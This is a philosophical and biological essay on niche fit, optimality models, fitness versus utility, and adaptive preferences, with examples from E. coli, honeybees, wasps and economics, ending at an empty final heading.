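# Is a System's Fit with Its Niche Optimal or Valuable? The System's Preferences, the Theorist's Goals, and AI

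## What does it mean to call a system's fit with its environment optimal or good?

Biologists often describe organisms as well adapted to their surroundings, or even optimal for them. They also explain much of what organisms do by its purpose, saying that the heart beats to move the blood and the swallow flies south to reach a warmer climate. Engineers talk about machines in the same way, and people now credit artificial intelligence (AI) systems with goals and preferences. People have long disputed what would make such claims true. Plato traced the purposes of living things to a divine craftsman outside them, while Aristotle placed them inside the organism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) recounts. After Darwin, most biologists gave up the craftsman but kept the language of purpose.

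The question is difficult partly because ordinary praise can combine four different claims. Someone who says a cactus is perfect for the desert may be making only a claim of fit, that the plant's traits match the conditions because it stores water where water is scarce. They may also mean that no available alternative would do better by some measure, which is a claim of optimality. They may be crediting the plant with an aim, that it stores water in order to survive the drought. Or they may mean that the match is a good thing, which raises the question of whether it is good for the cactus, the gardener, or the bats that feed on its flowers. Any of these claims can be true while others are false, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

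### Niche and fit

Ecologists use "niche" for a species' place in its community. *A vacant niche*, a history of the concept, cites a current definition of a niche as the physical and biological conditions a species needs to grow, survive and reproduce. A niche differs from a habitat, which is a place. Two species must live in the same location to share a habitat, but they can occupy similar niches in different ecosystems, as the American robin and the Eurasian blackbird do (Morrow, 2024, *Niches and Niche Models*).

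Ecologists disagree about what a niche includes. Some list features of the environment, such as temperature, food and nesting sites; others list what the species does, such as foraging at a certain ocean depth. A few philosophers find the definitions so inconsistent that they would drop the term. Morrow replies that the definitions are partial models of one thing, the interaction between a population and its environment. A niche, in a broad sense that covers machines as well as species, is the part of the environment that affects how a system persists, reproduces or performs.

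In the best-known model of the niche, which the ecologist G. E. Hutchinson proposed in 1957, each environmental factor that matters, such as temperature or humidity, is one axis of a space. The niche is the region of that space in which a population can persist. A population fits, in a plain descriptive sense, if its actual conditions lie inside the region. Saying that it fits doesn't imply that its conditions are better or worse than others in the region, or that the population's persistence is good.

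### The three inputs of optimality

An option is optimal if it is the best one available. Calling an option the best requires a set of options, constraints that rule some of them out, and an objective, which is the quantity used to rank the rest. If X is the set of options the constraints allow and *f* is the objective, then an option x* in X is optimal when f(x*) ≥ f(x) for every x in X. Changing the options, the constraints or the objective can change which option is optimal.

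*Aggregation Temperature of Escherichia coli Depends on Steepness of the Thermal Gradient* (Yang, Erickstad and colleagues, 2020) reports that in a rich medium the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* grows very slowly below 10°C, at about a quarter of its maximum rate at room temperature, and fastest between 35 and 40°C. Above 42°C, growth falls off steeply. Suppose a technician can set an incubator anywhere from 4 to 50°C and wants as many bacteria as possible. The optimum lies between 35 and 40°C. If a fault stops the incubator from going above 30°C, the optimum is 30°C. If the technician is using the incubator to store food and wants as few bacteria as possible, 4°C is a good setting. The bacterium's traits and the range of temperatures it tolerates are the same in all three cases. Its fit with its niche is therefore also the same, and that fit does not determine which objective the technician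 should use.

Saying that a niche poses problems for an organism to solve already assumes an objective, so it doesn't show that the niche sets one. Cold, for example, is a problem only if there is something it would prevent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defined fitness in terms of such problems: one organism is fitter than another if its traits solve the "design problems" of the environment more fully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* entry replies that "design problem" is either a vague metaphor or, taken literally, a problem relative to the overarching objective of leaving more descendants. Biologists who build optimality models have to state their objective explicitly. *Optimality Explanations* notes that the criterion in such a model should ideally be fitness, but that in most cases the modeller uses a stand-in that is easier to measure, such as average energy intake.

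### Fitness, utility and teleological language

Fitness is an organism's expected reproductive success. *The two faces of fitness* describes how biologists first used the word for vigour, or for the degree to which organisms "fit" into their environments. Avoiding predators and building a nest counted as fitness in that earlier sense, while the peacock's tail seemed not to. In the modern sense, the tail counts if it brings more offspring. The definition refers to expected success because, if fitness were simply the number of offspring, "the fittest leave the most offspring" would be true by definition. Many philosophers therefore treat fitness as a probabilistic disposition, comparable to fragility. A fit organism can have the bad luck to die childless, just as a fragile glass may never break. The average number of offspring per generation can be a misleading measure of fitness. If one lineage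 leaves two offspring per parent in every generation and another alternates between one and three, both average two. Over two generations, however, the steady lineage multiplies by four (2 × 2) and the fluctuating one only by three (1 × 3), and the gap compounds.

Utility belongs to economics and decision theory. It is a number that represents how an agent ranks outcomes by preference. For someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 will serve, and so will 100, 7 and 0, as long as only the order matters. Schulz (2014), in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, sets the two notions side by side. On the usual picture natural selection picks, from the set F of available traits, the one with the highest fitness *w*, and an economic agent picks, from the set A of available actions, the one with the highest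 utility *u*:

max { w(Fᵢ) | Fᵢ ∈ F }  and  max { u(Aᵢ) | Aᵢ ∈ A }

Ranking by an organism's preferences has the same form as ranking by what is biologically good for it, but a different objective. The two rankings will tend to agree where organisms prefer what is biologically good for them, and selection gives some reason to expect that they often do. But Schulz points out that in a cultural species like ours, a taste for what is popular or entertaining can spread even if it is bad for reproduction.

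Teleological language describes or explains something by what it is for or what it aims at. Examples include the seventeenth-century physician William Harvey's statement that the chief function of the heart is to pump blood, and a modern zoologist's hypothesis about the function of stotting, the stiff-legged leap of a gazelle. The biologist Ernst Mayr listed the reasons such statements make scientists uneasy. They can seem to imply that there is a special life force or that a future result causes a present event, both of which conflict with mechanistic explanation. They can also seem to attribute a mind to something that has none. Other critics have complained that such statements can't be tested.

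Teleological statements come in at least two sorts, those about functions and those about goals. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that we can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Only whole organisms, or behaviour and other processes, can have goals. Even when a behaviour has both a function and a goal, the two may differ. Freshwater plankton move up and down over the course of a day, and experiments with artificial light suggest that their goal is to keep the light around them constant. But the function of this movement is probably to secure something that varies with light, such as safety from predators.

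A thing's purpose can also differ from its benefits. Noses hold up glasses, which is useful, but almost nobody thinks that noses are for that. The philosopher Robert Cummins analysed a part's function as its contribution to some capacity of the larger system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on this analysis, a part can have a function in producing disease or death. Some commentators count this against Cummins and others in his favour, but the analysis is at least coherent, so having a function does not by itself mean doing some good.

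### A thermostat, a bacterium and a person in one room

Suppose a room is at 28°C, and a thermostat set to 28°C switches a heater on and off. The room also contains a bowl of broth with *E. coli* in it and a woman who would prefer the room to be at 21°C.

A thermostat that keeps a room at 28°C fits its environment because its sensor works in that range and its switching keeps pace with the heat the room loses. Whether it is optimal depends on the objective. It may be the best device available for keeping the temperature steady, but switching the heater off would save more fuel. Whether the thermostat aims at 28°C depends on what counts as a goal. In 1943 the mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleagues argued that to attribute purpose to an animal or a machine means no more than "purpose controlled by feed-back", and the thermostat meets that test. Philosophers who tie goals to a mind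 that represents what it wants would say that the only aim here belongs to whoever set the dial. Both views require more than reaching an endpoint, since a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl does that and few would say it has a goal. Hardly anyone would say that 28°C is good for the thermostat, and the woman sitting in the room dislikes it.

The bacterium fits too, since it grows at 28°C, though the broth is too cool if the objective is growth rate. The bacterium's own aim is harder to identify, because where the cells gather depends on the temperature gradient. Experiments on tethered cells suggested that *E. coli* seeks warmth below 37°C and cold above it, as it might if it aimed at its best temperature for growth. Yang and colleagues tested free-swimming cells by sending a suspension of bacteria slowly down a channel half a millimetre wide, with hot water flowing along one side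 and cold water along the other. When the temperature rose by 27°C per millimetre, the cells collected at about 40°C. At 53°C per millimetre, they collected at about 30°C, although nothing suggests that their best growth temperature had shifted. In shallow gradients over a narrow range, they tended to end up against a wall, at the hottest or coldest point available.

The chemistry of the medium also matters. *Mechanism of bidirectional thermotaxis in Escherichia coli* reports that the cells gather near their growth optimum when the amino acid serine is present, and move toward hotter areas when both serine and another amino acid, aspartate, are absent. Yang and colleagues found the cells gathering at intermediate temperatures even without these attractants, so the results do not fully agree. One can describe the cells as aiming at the growth optimum and often missing, or as aiming at whatever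 temperature balances their receptors. Okasha concludes that, in general, a process's behaviour heavily underdetermines its goal. In the broth this question hardly arises, because the temperature is nearly even and the bacterium has no gradient to follow. Growth there is bad for anyone who eats the broth, though it may be good for the bacterium, if anything is.

The woman also fits the room, since her body copes with 28°C. The room may be close to ideal for drying laundry, but it is poor for sleeping. Her aim is the least controversial of the three. She gets up to open a window because she wants the room cooler. The present temperature is bad for her by her own preferences, even though she fits it. If her twin sat in the armchair instead, with the same body but a liking for heat, the same 28°C would be good for the twin.

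### Where the objective comes from

Anyone who calls the room optimal, or says what the bacterium's swimming is for, is assuming an objective. There are two main views about where that objective comes from.

One answer is that the standard comes from the system's own preferences. An outcome has value for a system because the system prefers it. This is called agent-relative value, though writers on ethics use that phrase in another sense. On this view, the woman's 21°C has a value that the thermostat's 28°C lacks, because she has preferences and the thermostat doesn't. Whether any outcome has value for the bacterium depends on whether it prefers anything. Some philosophers take a middle position, that the way an organism works can set standards for it even if it has no preferences.

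The other answer is that the objective comes from the theorist, the person describing the system in order to explain or predict it. A microbiologist may treat the cells as seeking the best temperature for growth because this helps explain where they gather. If another description explains more, the microbiologist should switch. On this view, a goal description is judged by its theorist-relative value, which is its worth for the aims of the person who uses it. Kant held an earlier, distantly related view that humans inevitably understand living things as purposive, but that the purposes are only apparent and reflect the limits of our faculties. The best-known modern relative of the theorist-based answer is Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

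The theorist's answer is ambiguous because "value" may belong to the description or to the thing described, and either can be valuable without the other. Okasha asks whether goal attributions state objective facts, reflect a human bias, or work as a heuristic, an aid to discovery that can be useful without being literally true. For example, evolutionary biologists explain why female rats kill their malformed young by saying that the mothers know the young won't survive and don't want to waste resources on them. If that way of talking leads a biologist to a correct account of the behaviour, it has been valuable to the biologist, but it does not follow that the rats know any such thing or that the deaths are good for anyone. Similarly, an epidemiologist can find it useful to describe a virus as trying to spread while hoping that it doesn't spread.

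The reverse can happen too. *Portia* spiders make long detours to reach their prey, even losing sight of it on the way. Experiments that Okasha cites found that the spider follows a simple rule of thumb, moving according to the horizontal lines in its field of vision, though it appears to have planned its route. Describing the spider in terms of plans would make it harder to understand, no matter how much it gains from its meal.

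## What do biologists' optimality models show, and where does the quantity maximised come from?

A biologist's optimality model needs the same three inputs as the technician's incubator. The options are the behaviours open to an animal, and the constraints are limits such as how much a bee can carry. The objective, which biologists call a currency, is usually a stand-in for fitness. The modeller works out which behaviour yields the most of the currency and compares the answer with what real animals do. Genes don't appear in the calculation. Potochnik (2008), in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, describes the output as a prediction of which trait would predominate under selection if the population had enough time to settle in its present environment.

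### Two trips and two currencies

In this invented example, a forager can make either of two trips.

| | Trip A | Trip B |
|---|---|---|
| Energy gained | 10 | 20 |
| Energy spent | 1 | 4 |
| Minutes | 10 | 14 |
| Net energy per minute | 0.9 | 1.14 |
| Energy gained per unit spent | 10 | 5 |

Trip B is optimal if the currency is net energy per minute, and trip A is optimal if it is energy gained per unit spent. The first three rows give no reason to prefer either currency. To choose, a biologist would need to know what the forager runs short of. Suppose it has only 140 minutes left before winter. Fourteen A trips would bring in a net 126 units and ten B trips 160, so B is better. Now suppose that time is plentiful but the forager's wings wear out once it has spent 40 units of energy on flying. It can make forty A trips, for a net 360 units, or ten B trips, for 160, so A is better. Both calculations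 assume that the forager does better the more food it brings home, which needs separate evidence.

### Honeybees that leave with room to spare

Honeybees often leave a patch with plenty of nectar before filling their crop, the sac in which they carry nectar home. Schmid-Hempel, Kacelnik and Houston (1985), in *Honeybees maximize efficiency by not filling their crop*, asked whether energy alone could explain this. They trained bees to visit three artificial flowers 30 metres from the hive, each holding one microlitre of sugar solution, and refilled each flower after every visit so the food never ran out. They used a sliding cover to control how long a bee had to fly about between flowers. Each of the twelve bees had a different average interval, from about 4 seconds to about 50.

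Their model adds up the energy gained (G), the energy spent (C) and the time taken (T) over a round trip, including the bee's stay in the hive. It compares two currencies, the net rate (G − C)/T and the efficiency (G − C)/C. Efficiency equals G/C − 1, so it ranks trips in the same order as G/C, the energy gained per unit spent.

The weight of the nectar makes a partial load worthwhile. A bee uses about 1% more energy in flight for each milligram it carries. If it visits N flowers and takes a load w from each, it flies between them carrying w, then 2w, and so on up to (N − 1)w. The extra energy spent on those flights grows with N(N − 1)/2, while the energy gained grows only with N. At some point another flower no longer improves the ratio of energy gained to energy spent.

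When flowers are 20 seconds apart, a bee that maximises net rate should visit 55 of them, which about fills its crop, while a bee that maximises efficiency should leave after 19. Real bees behaved much more as the efficiency model predicts. Schmid-Hempel and colleagues also made a separate prediction for each bee from its own travel, feeding and hive times. The rate model's predictions differed significantly from what the bees did (t = 8.54, P < 0.001), while the efficiency model's did not (t = 0.43, P > 0.1). The efficiency model still fit better when they doubled or halved the metabolic rates they had assumed.

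The match is looser than those figures suggest. The best-fitting line was observed visits = 0.66 × predicted visits + 8.30. On that line, a bee predicted to visit 15 flowers visits about 18, and one predicted to visit 35 visits about 31. The second t value comes from a test of the average error, in which overshoots and undershoots cancel out. Errors in the measured inputs can also flatten such a line, so the line doesn't refute the model, but it is a reason not to take "no significant difference" to mean that the model is correct.

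Schmid-Hempel and colleagues suggested that bees maximise efficiency because a worker can do only a limited amount of flying in her lifetime, and they cited earlier evidence that a bee's flight metabolism deteriorates with use. This is the worn-wings case from the invented example. If a hive can raise only so many workers in a season, it will collect more food when each worker gets as much as she can from her limited flying. The currency therefore came from a hypothesis about bee physiology and about what limits a hive. The model does not depend on whether a bee prefers a light load.

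According to Higginson and Gilbert (2004), later work on foraging bees has usually assumed that efficiency is the currency. Stabentheiner and Kovac (2016), in *Honeybee economics*, found that the currency depends on the food. They calculated how much energy 22 bees used at an artificial flower from the carbon dioxide the bees gave off. When sugar solution flowed freely, the bees spent extra energy on warming themselves, which let them drink faster and raised their net intake rate. When the flow was only 15 microlitres a minute, they saved energy. Stabentheiner and Kovac could not confirm that bees gain efficiency by leaving with a partly filled crop, though their bees fed at a single flower and so did not carry a growing load from one flower to the next.

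### What a good match would prove

Even a perfect match would leave open how much of the trait selection explains. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, distinguish three claims that a biologist might make about a trait:

- (U) Natural selection played some role in its evolution.
- (I) Natural selection was an important cause of its evolution.
- (O) Natural selection is a sufficient explanation of its evolution, and the trait is locally optimal.

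A trait is locally optimal if it is the best of the variants that could realistically arise in that population. Selection is a sufficient explanation of a trait if a model that includes only selection predicts the trait as well as a model that also includes other factors, such as chance and genetic obstacles. Orzack and Sober define adaptationism as the thesis that (O) holds for most traits above the molecular level. Many biologists who reject adaptationism would still accept (U) for nearly every trait.

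Their test of (O) has two parts. The model's numerical predictions must agree with the data by ordinary statistical standards, not just get the direction right. Individuals must also fit the predictions equally well. Suppose a model predicts that each animal should dig a nest 60% of the time and take over another's nest 40% of the time. A population in which 60% of the animals always dig and 40% always take over matches those figures, but no animal in it follows the optimal strategy.

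A study of digger wasps in New Hampshire passed both parts. A female chooses between digging and entering about a dozen times in her six-week life, and the predicted mix closely matched the observed one. Individual females did not differ significantly in their mix. The same model failed for a population in Michigan. In the parasitic wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*, models of how females adjust the ratio of sons to daughters predicted the trend for most of the strains tested but missed the exact values, and some strains fitted better than others. Orzack and Sober conclude that selection was important there but that the data don't support optimality. They looked at hundreds of other studies and found none with both kinds of evidence. By this standard, the honeybee experiment supports (I) better than (O), because its main test averages over the bees and does not check whether they all fit the model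 equally well.

Biologists sometimes back up individual models with a general principle, that natural selection maximises fitness. Birch, in *Fitness maximization*, finds four separate claims behind that phrase:

| | Where evolution settles | Which way it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Average fitness of the population | Populations are stable exactly where average fitness is at a peak | Selection reliably raises average fitness |
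| Fitness of individuals | Populations are stable exactly where every organism has the best feasible trait | Selection reliably moves populations toward that point |

None of the four claims entails any of the others. Sickle-cell anaemia shows that one of the two claims in the left-hand column can be true while the other is false. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, while two copies cause anaemia. In an invented example, people with one copy have a fitness of 1, people with no copies 0.9 and people with two copies 0.2. In the standard model, selection then keeps the sickle-cell version at one-ninth of all copies of the gene, which maximises average fitness at about 0.91. Yet about 79% of people have no copy and no protection, and just over 1% have anaemia. Selection can't give everyone the best trait, because parents with one copy each will have some children with none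 and some with two.

The claims about average fitness are harder to defend. Birch describes models in which average fitness falls even though selection is the only force acting. When an organism's success depends on what others do, a population can even settle where average fitness is at a minimum. Each organism may still be doing the best it can given what the others do, so the claim about individuals can hold. An optimality model can therefore be right about every animal in a population while the population as a whole does badly, even measured by fitness.

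Defenders of the individual version usually appeal to the long run. A mutation might one day protect against malaria without the risk of anaemia, and replace the sickle-cell arrangement. Birch accepts that this can happen, but says it depends on how often useful mutations arise and how long the environment stays the same. He concludes that theory alone can't guarantee that traits will be optimal. Behavioural ecologists who ignore genetics are making a bet that the biologist Alan Grafen named the "phenotypic gambit".

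### Using the models without adaptationism

Potochnik argues that most biologists who use optimality models don't need (O) to be true. In what she calls the strong use, the modeller claims that selection is the only important influence on a trait, which is true if and only if (O) is. In the weak use, the modeller claims only to have represented selection's part correctly, so the model can succeed even if chance or genetics keeps the trait away from the predicted optimum. Some biologists use the models even more loosely, to explore how selection might have shaped a trait they don't yet know much about. Potochnik's evidence is the way biologists test their models. They mostly check the assumptions about fitness, heredity and the available options, and rarely try to establish that the trait is exactly at its optimum.

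Even in the weak use, a useful model has to be realistic about which alternatives could evolve. Suppose that running on two legs would serve kangaroos better than hopping. A model that showed this might describe the selective advantage correctly, but it would be of little interest, because the first changes from hopping toward running would make a kangaroo worse at moving around.

Birch thinks that even the weak use claims too much. A modeller who knows nothing about the genetics behind a trait can't be sure of having described selection's role correctly, and is partly lucky if the description is right. He would treat optimality models as a source of plausible hypotheses, which biologists should not count as knowledge until they understand the genetics. This seems too strict for cases like the digger wasps, where researchers measured individuals and the model could have failed, as it did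 in Michigan. His view is more plausible where the only evidence for a model is that it gives roughly the right answer.

### Can a failed model always be rescued?

Critics of adaptationism have long complained that its supporters never have to admit they are wrong. When one optimality model fails, supporters can say they overlooked a disadvantage of the trait and build another model.

The invented forager shows how easy this is. Suppose it keeps choosing trip A although the biologist's model, based on net energy per minute, predicts trip B. The biologist could propose that trip B passes a hawk's nest and count the danger as a loss of 4 units of energy. Trip B's net gain then drops from 16 units to 12, or 0.86 per minute, and trip A becomes optimal. If the forager instead chose trip B and the biologist favoured energy gained per unit spent, the biologist could propose that the forager spends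 an overlooked 2 units on trip A. That would cut trip A's gain per unit spent from 10 to 3.3, below trip B's 5. If there is no limit on what the biologist can add, no choice could count against the model. There is also a general proof that any deterministic behaviour is optimal for some objective.

Orzack and Sober reply that stories about chance and genetic obstacles are just as easy to invent, so if this objection made adaptationism untestable, the rival view that evolution has several important causes would be untestable too. Their more useful reply is that a new constraint needs independent support. In the hawk example, the biologist could count hawk attacks along the route, or cover the nest and see whether the forager switches to trip B. If it keeps choosing trip A, the hawk was not the explanation. Orzack and Sober also require the revised model to fit all the individuals equally well,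 and a model with an invented constraint may fail that test.

The honeybee study is a real example of adding a term to a model. Earlier models had predicted full crops, and Schmid-Hempel and colleagues added the energy bees spend carrying nectar. They took the size of this term from separate research on bee metabolism, so they weren't free to choose whatever number would give the right crop loads, and other researchers could check it. *Changes in the metabolic rate of the foraging honeybee* reports that, among bees with the same weight in their crops, metabolic rate rose with the rate of reward at the food source. It concludes that the carried weight does not determine the energy spent on foraging, and that the efficiency hypothesis therefore loses support. A defender could answer that the 1985 model counts the energy spent carrying weight only in flight, while these measurements concern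 visits to a food source. Experiments can settle this disagreement, since it is about bee metabolism.

An independently measured currency thus makes a particular model testable, but it doesn't refute someone who believes that a successful optimality model must exist for every trait, however many models have failed. Orzack and Sober's response is to count how many studies find optimal traits. They suggest that forty or fifty properly designed studies would be enough, and that if 45 out of 50 found optimal traits, adaptationism would be a reasonable conclusion.

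### Photon counting

Measuring each cost separately is not always enough, because costs and benefits may come in different units. Bialek (2026), in *Optimization principles, revisited*, gives the example of human vision on a dark night, when single photons, the smallest units of light, make a measurable difference to what we see. The eye's rod cells also produce random signals in complete darkness, and this noise limits how reliably anyone could count photons. The retina's circuits filter the rods' output in a way that suits both the signal and the noise. Bialek judges that it would be very hard for the system to do better.

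But evolution may not favour such an eye. Better night vision helps an animal find food and mates in dimmer light, but rods are among the most metabolically active cells in the body. Bialek says we might be able to estimate how much energy they use, but we have no idea how to compare that with the benefit. An animal whose eyes were less sensitive but used less energy might leave more descendants. So the retina can be close to optimal at counting photons without anyone knowing whether it is optimal for fitness.

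Neuroscientists often call theories of this kind normative. *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020) uses the word for theories that answer "why" questions rather than "what" or "how" questions, although it can sound like a verdict on what is good. Bialek also says that the choice of quantity can be mistaken. Proposing that a system maximises some quantity X expresses a hunch that X matters in the organism's life. To turn the hunch into science, researchers must define X exactly and explain what stops it from growing without limit. Ideally, they then measure X, compare it with its theoretical maximum, and test the theory's other predictions.

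The compound eyes of insects come close to meeting these demands. Such an eye consists of many small lenses on a rounded head. With lenses of width *d* on a head of radius *R*, each lens covers an angle of about *d*/*R*, so smaller lenses give a finer image. But light of wavelength λ spreads out as it passes through a lens, blurring the image by an angle of about λ/*d*, which is worse for small lenses. The best compromise is where the two are equal:

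*d*/*R* = λ/*d*, so *d* = √(λ*R*)

For light with a wavelength of half a micrometre and a head with a radius of one millimetre, the best lens width is about 22 micrometres. A head four times as large should have lenses only twice as wide. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow measured insects in a museum collection in Cambridge and found that lens size grew with the square root of head size. The formula has no adjustable numbers that he could have tuned to fit his measurements. It assumes that sharpness is what matters, but sharpness matters less in dim light, where wider lenses help by catching more photons.

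Bialek describes a case that complicates the use of variation as evidence against optimality. In a model of the retina, a regular grid of receptors captured the most information, but a completely random arrangement was only a few percent worse over a wide range of conditions. Individuals can therefore be built very differently and still perform almost equally well. This is compatible with Orzack and Sober's test if the trait being tested is performance, but if it is the arrangement of the receptors, the test would count the differences against optimality even though they hardly affect how well the eye works.

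### Is there one scale for all of life?

Bialek looks for a different X in each system. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, offer reasons to doubt that one X could cover them all. Physicists can often work out an object's path by finding the one that minimises or maximises a certain quantity. To do so, they must specify in advance which variables describe the object and what states it could be in. Longo and colleagues argue that nobody can specify these in advance for evolution, because evolution keeps producing new functions.

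Longo and colleagues' main example is the swim bladder, a sac of gas that keeps a fish at a steady depth. On their account, it evolved from lungfish lungs after water got into some of them. Its function was new, and once the bladder existed, a worm or bacterium could evolve to live inside it. They say that the possible uses of an organism's parts are "indefinite and unorderable", so no list of them could be complete. They add that evolution branches, and that we can't compare organs and functions on different branches.

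The argument against a law of evolution also applies to optimality. If there is no common scale for floating, hearing and counting photons, there is no single kind of performance that all organisms could be maximising. Fitness doesn't provide this scale, because biologists use it to compare variants that compete within a population. A bacterium can leave more descendants in a week than a whale does in its lifetime, but that doesn't make the bacterium better designed.

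The argument is much weaker against models of one trait in one kind of animal. Longo and colleagues accept that we can propose an ordering "locally" when it helps us understand something. The honeybee and insect-eye models are local in this way, and so is Orzack and Sober's definition of optimality, which excludes options such as an elephant escaping predators by flying. Biologists can also study existing functions even though new ones are hard to predict. Nobody could have predicted that a lung would become a swim bladder, but a biologist can now measure how well a swim bladder keeps a fish at its depth.

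## Is fitting a niche the same as getting what one prefers?

A swim bladder that holds a fish at a steady depth does well by a measure that a biologist chose. Whether that depth is good for the fish is another matter, and on the strictest preference view it is good only if the fish prefers to be there. Applied to niches in general, the view rests on this argument:

1. Calling something the best requires a ranking of options.
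2. A ranking gives things value only if someone holds it, which means preferring the higher-ranked options to the lower ones.
3. A match between an organism and its niche contains no such ranking.
4. So the match is good only if the organism prefers it.

The definition of optimality implies that "best" requires a ranking. But the conclusion is about "good", so a defender has to make the small additional assumption that a good state is one that ranks above some alternative, such as being too hot or being dead.

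It is less clear whether a match contains a ranking, because a niche can be used to rank things in many ways. A biologist can rank the temperatures that *E. coli* tolerates by growth rate, by how long a cell survives, or by distance from the lethal limit. Fitness also ranks competing variants, whether or not anyone cares about the result. But the match doesn't include anyone who prefers the top of one of these rankings to the bottom, so the argument depends on whether a ranking that nobody holds can make anything good.

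The philosopher William James argued in his 1891 Yale address, *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life*, that nothing can be good or bad in a universe without feelings. He imagined a universe of purely physical facts, with no God and no spectator, and concluded that no state of it could be better than another. Someone might call a state good for producing some further state, but no one in that universe wants the further state either. "Betterness is not a physical relation," he wrote. Once the universe contains one sentient being, whatever that being feels to be good is good for that being. If a second being has different tastes, the same object can be good for one and bad for the other. The thought experiment is most persuasive for a universe of rocks and gas. James meant it to cover everything without feelings, so a planet of forests would also have no value, which is less obvious.

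Even if James is right, the conclusion doesn't follow yet. If a gardener is glad that a cactus thrives, the cactus's fit with its niche has value because someone prefers it, although the cactus prefers nothing. To get from someone's preferences to the organism's, the argument also needs the claim that what is good *for* an organism depends on that organism's own preferences.

Applied to people, this is the desire-fulfilment theory of well-being. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014) gives its simplest form, in which getting what we want is good in itself for us, and wanting what doesn't come about is bad for us. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that people call good whatever they desire, and that nothing is good "simply". The economist John Harsanyi held that in judging what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". In support of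 this view, the philosopher Peter Railton argued that what is valuable for a person must have some connection with what she would find attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. Heathwood agrees that it is hard to believe we could benefit someone by giving her things that will never interest her. He adds that the theory can explain the appeal of its rivals. On this account, friendship and knowledge look like goods for everyone because nearly everyone wants them.

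All these arguments start from people, who have preferences. They give much stronger support to the claim that a person's preferences matter to her good than to the claim that nothing can be good for a thing without preferences.

### The analogy between fitness and utility

Fit and preference might still coincide in practice. If selection has shaped what organisms want, they may mostly want what helps them survive and breed. Some theorists treat fitness and utility as nearly the same quantity. In 1987 William Cooper, who tried to derive decision theory from evolutionary theory, described expected utilities as something like an organism's internal estimates of its fitness. In a 2011 paper, Okasha compared the role of utility in rational choice, where agents try to maximise it, to the role of fitness in natural selection, which loosely speaking tends to maximise fitness.

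If the analogy held, biologists and economists could use each other's results. Biologists know that a lineage whose offspring numbers fluctuate falls behind a steady one with the same average, so an economist might infer that people are averse to risk. Conversely, if red knots, a kind of wading bird, turned out to choose food by balancing the utility of eating now against that of learning where else to find food, a biologist might infer that the habit is an adaptation.

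Schulz accepts that fitness and utility often rank options in a similar order, but he doubts that they play the same role in biology and economics. He tests this by comparing two ways to reduce a mismatch between an organism and its world. The organism can change the world to suit itself, or it can change its preferences to suit the world.

### Changing the niche

Prairie dogs face extreme swings in temperature. A population could evolve hardier bodies, or it could dig tunnels, where the temperature is steadier. Digging is an example of niche construction, in which organisms change the environment that selects among them. Uller and Helantera (2017) use "selective niche construction" for lasting changes to an environment that affect the fitness of the organisms that made them, and of their descendants. Broader definitions also include migration, photosynthesis and harmful changes, but Schulz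 considers only changes that help.

Take some invented figures for expected offspring, with the cost of digging already subtracted.

| | Thin coat | Thick coat |
|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Tunnels | 3.1 | 2.8 |

Without tunnels, the best a prairie dog can do is 2.6, with a thick coat. With tunnels it is 3.1, with a thin one. Selection should therefore favour digging. If *w* is fitness before the change and *w′* is fitness after it, niche construction should evolve when

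max *w′*(Fᵢ) > max *w*(Fᵢ)

A biologist can compare the two rows because every figure in them counts expected offspring.

Biologists disagree about how much niche construction matters to evolutionary theory. Laland and Sterelny (2006), in *Seven Reasons (Not) to Neglect Niche Construction*, discuss the case for treating it as an evolutionary process in its own right. On the older picture, organisms adapt to their environments, but environments never adapt to organisms. Fromhage and Houston (2022), in *Biological adaptation in light of the Lewontin–Williams (a)symmetry*, reply that the older picture concerns change directed toward traits that raise fitness, which involves far more than organisms and environments affecting each other. Both sides can accept the arithmetic above. As Schulz points out, evolutionary theory gives no reason to doubt that organisms can reach a good fit by changing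 their surroundings, and how often they do so is a question for fieldwork.

### Changing one's preferences

Someone who longs for a new car might come to prefer keeping her old car and her savings. Philosophers call a preference that someone has adjusted to her circumstances an adaptive preference. Consumers often come to prefer what they own. Patients judge their lives by different standards as their health changes. Oppressed people sometimes seem to come to prefer a life with few freedoms. Someone with an adaptive preference changes what she wants, whereas the fox in the fable of the fox and the grapes changes his belief about how the grapes taste.

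The car owner's decision looks like the prairie dogs' case, with utility in place of fitness. These figures are also invented.

| | Buy new car | Buy used car | Keep old car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old preferences | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| New preferences | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| New preferences, rescaled | 4 | 10 | 16 |

Going by the first two rows, she should keep her old preferences, since the best she can do is 10 with them and 8 with the new ones. But the third row represents exactly the same preferences as the second, with every number doubled. The order of the options is the same. Her choices between gambles are also the same, because in both rows the used car lies halfway between the other two options, so she would be indifferent between having it and tossing a coin to decide which of the others she gets. Yet going by the first and third rows, she should change her preferences, since the best she can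 do is 16 with the new ones and 10 with the old.

In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard theory of choice under risk, an economist may replace any utility function *u* with *au* + *b*, as long as *a* is positive, because both functions represent the same preferences. Comparing utilities across two sets of preferences is therefore meaningless, like asking whether 20 degrees is colder than 50 degrees without knowing which figure is in Celsius and which in Fahrenheit.

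Biologists rescale fitness too. In the sickle-cell example, people with one copy of the gene had a fitness of 1, which did not mean they had one child each. But biologists multiply every competitor's fitness by the same factor. Doubling only the second row of the prairie-dog table would falsely imply that animals with tunnels have twice as many young as they do.

Schulz explains the difference by what the numbers represent. A difference in fitness always represents a difference in the tendency to leave offspring, but a difference in utility may represent a difference in expected pleasure, moral commitment or something else, and no single scale suits them all. Another reason is that economists often want to know only which option a person would choose, while biologists also want to know how fast a trait will spread, which depends on how much fitter it is.

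### Can a common scale be added?

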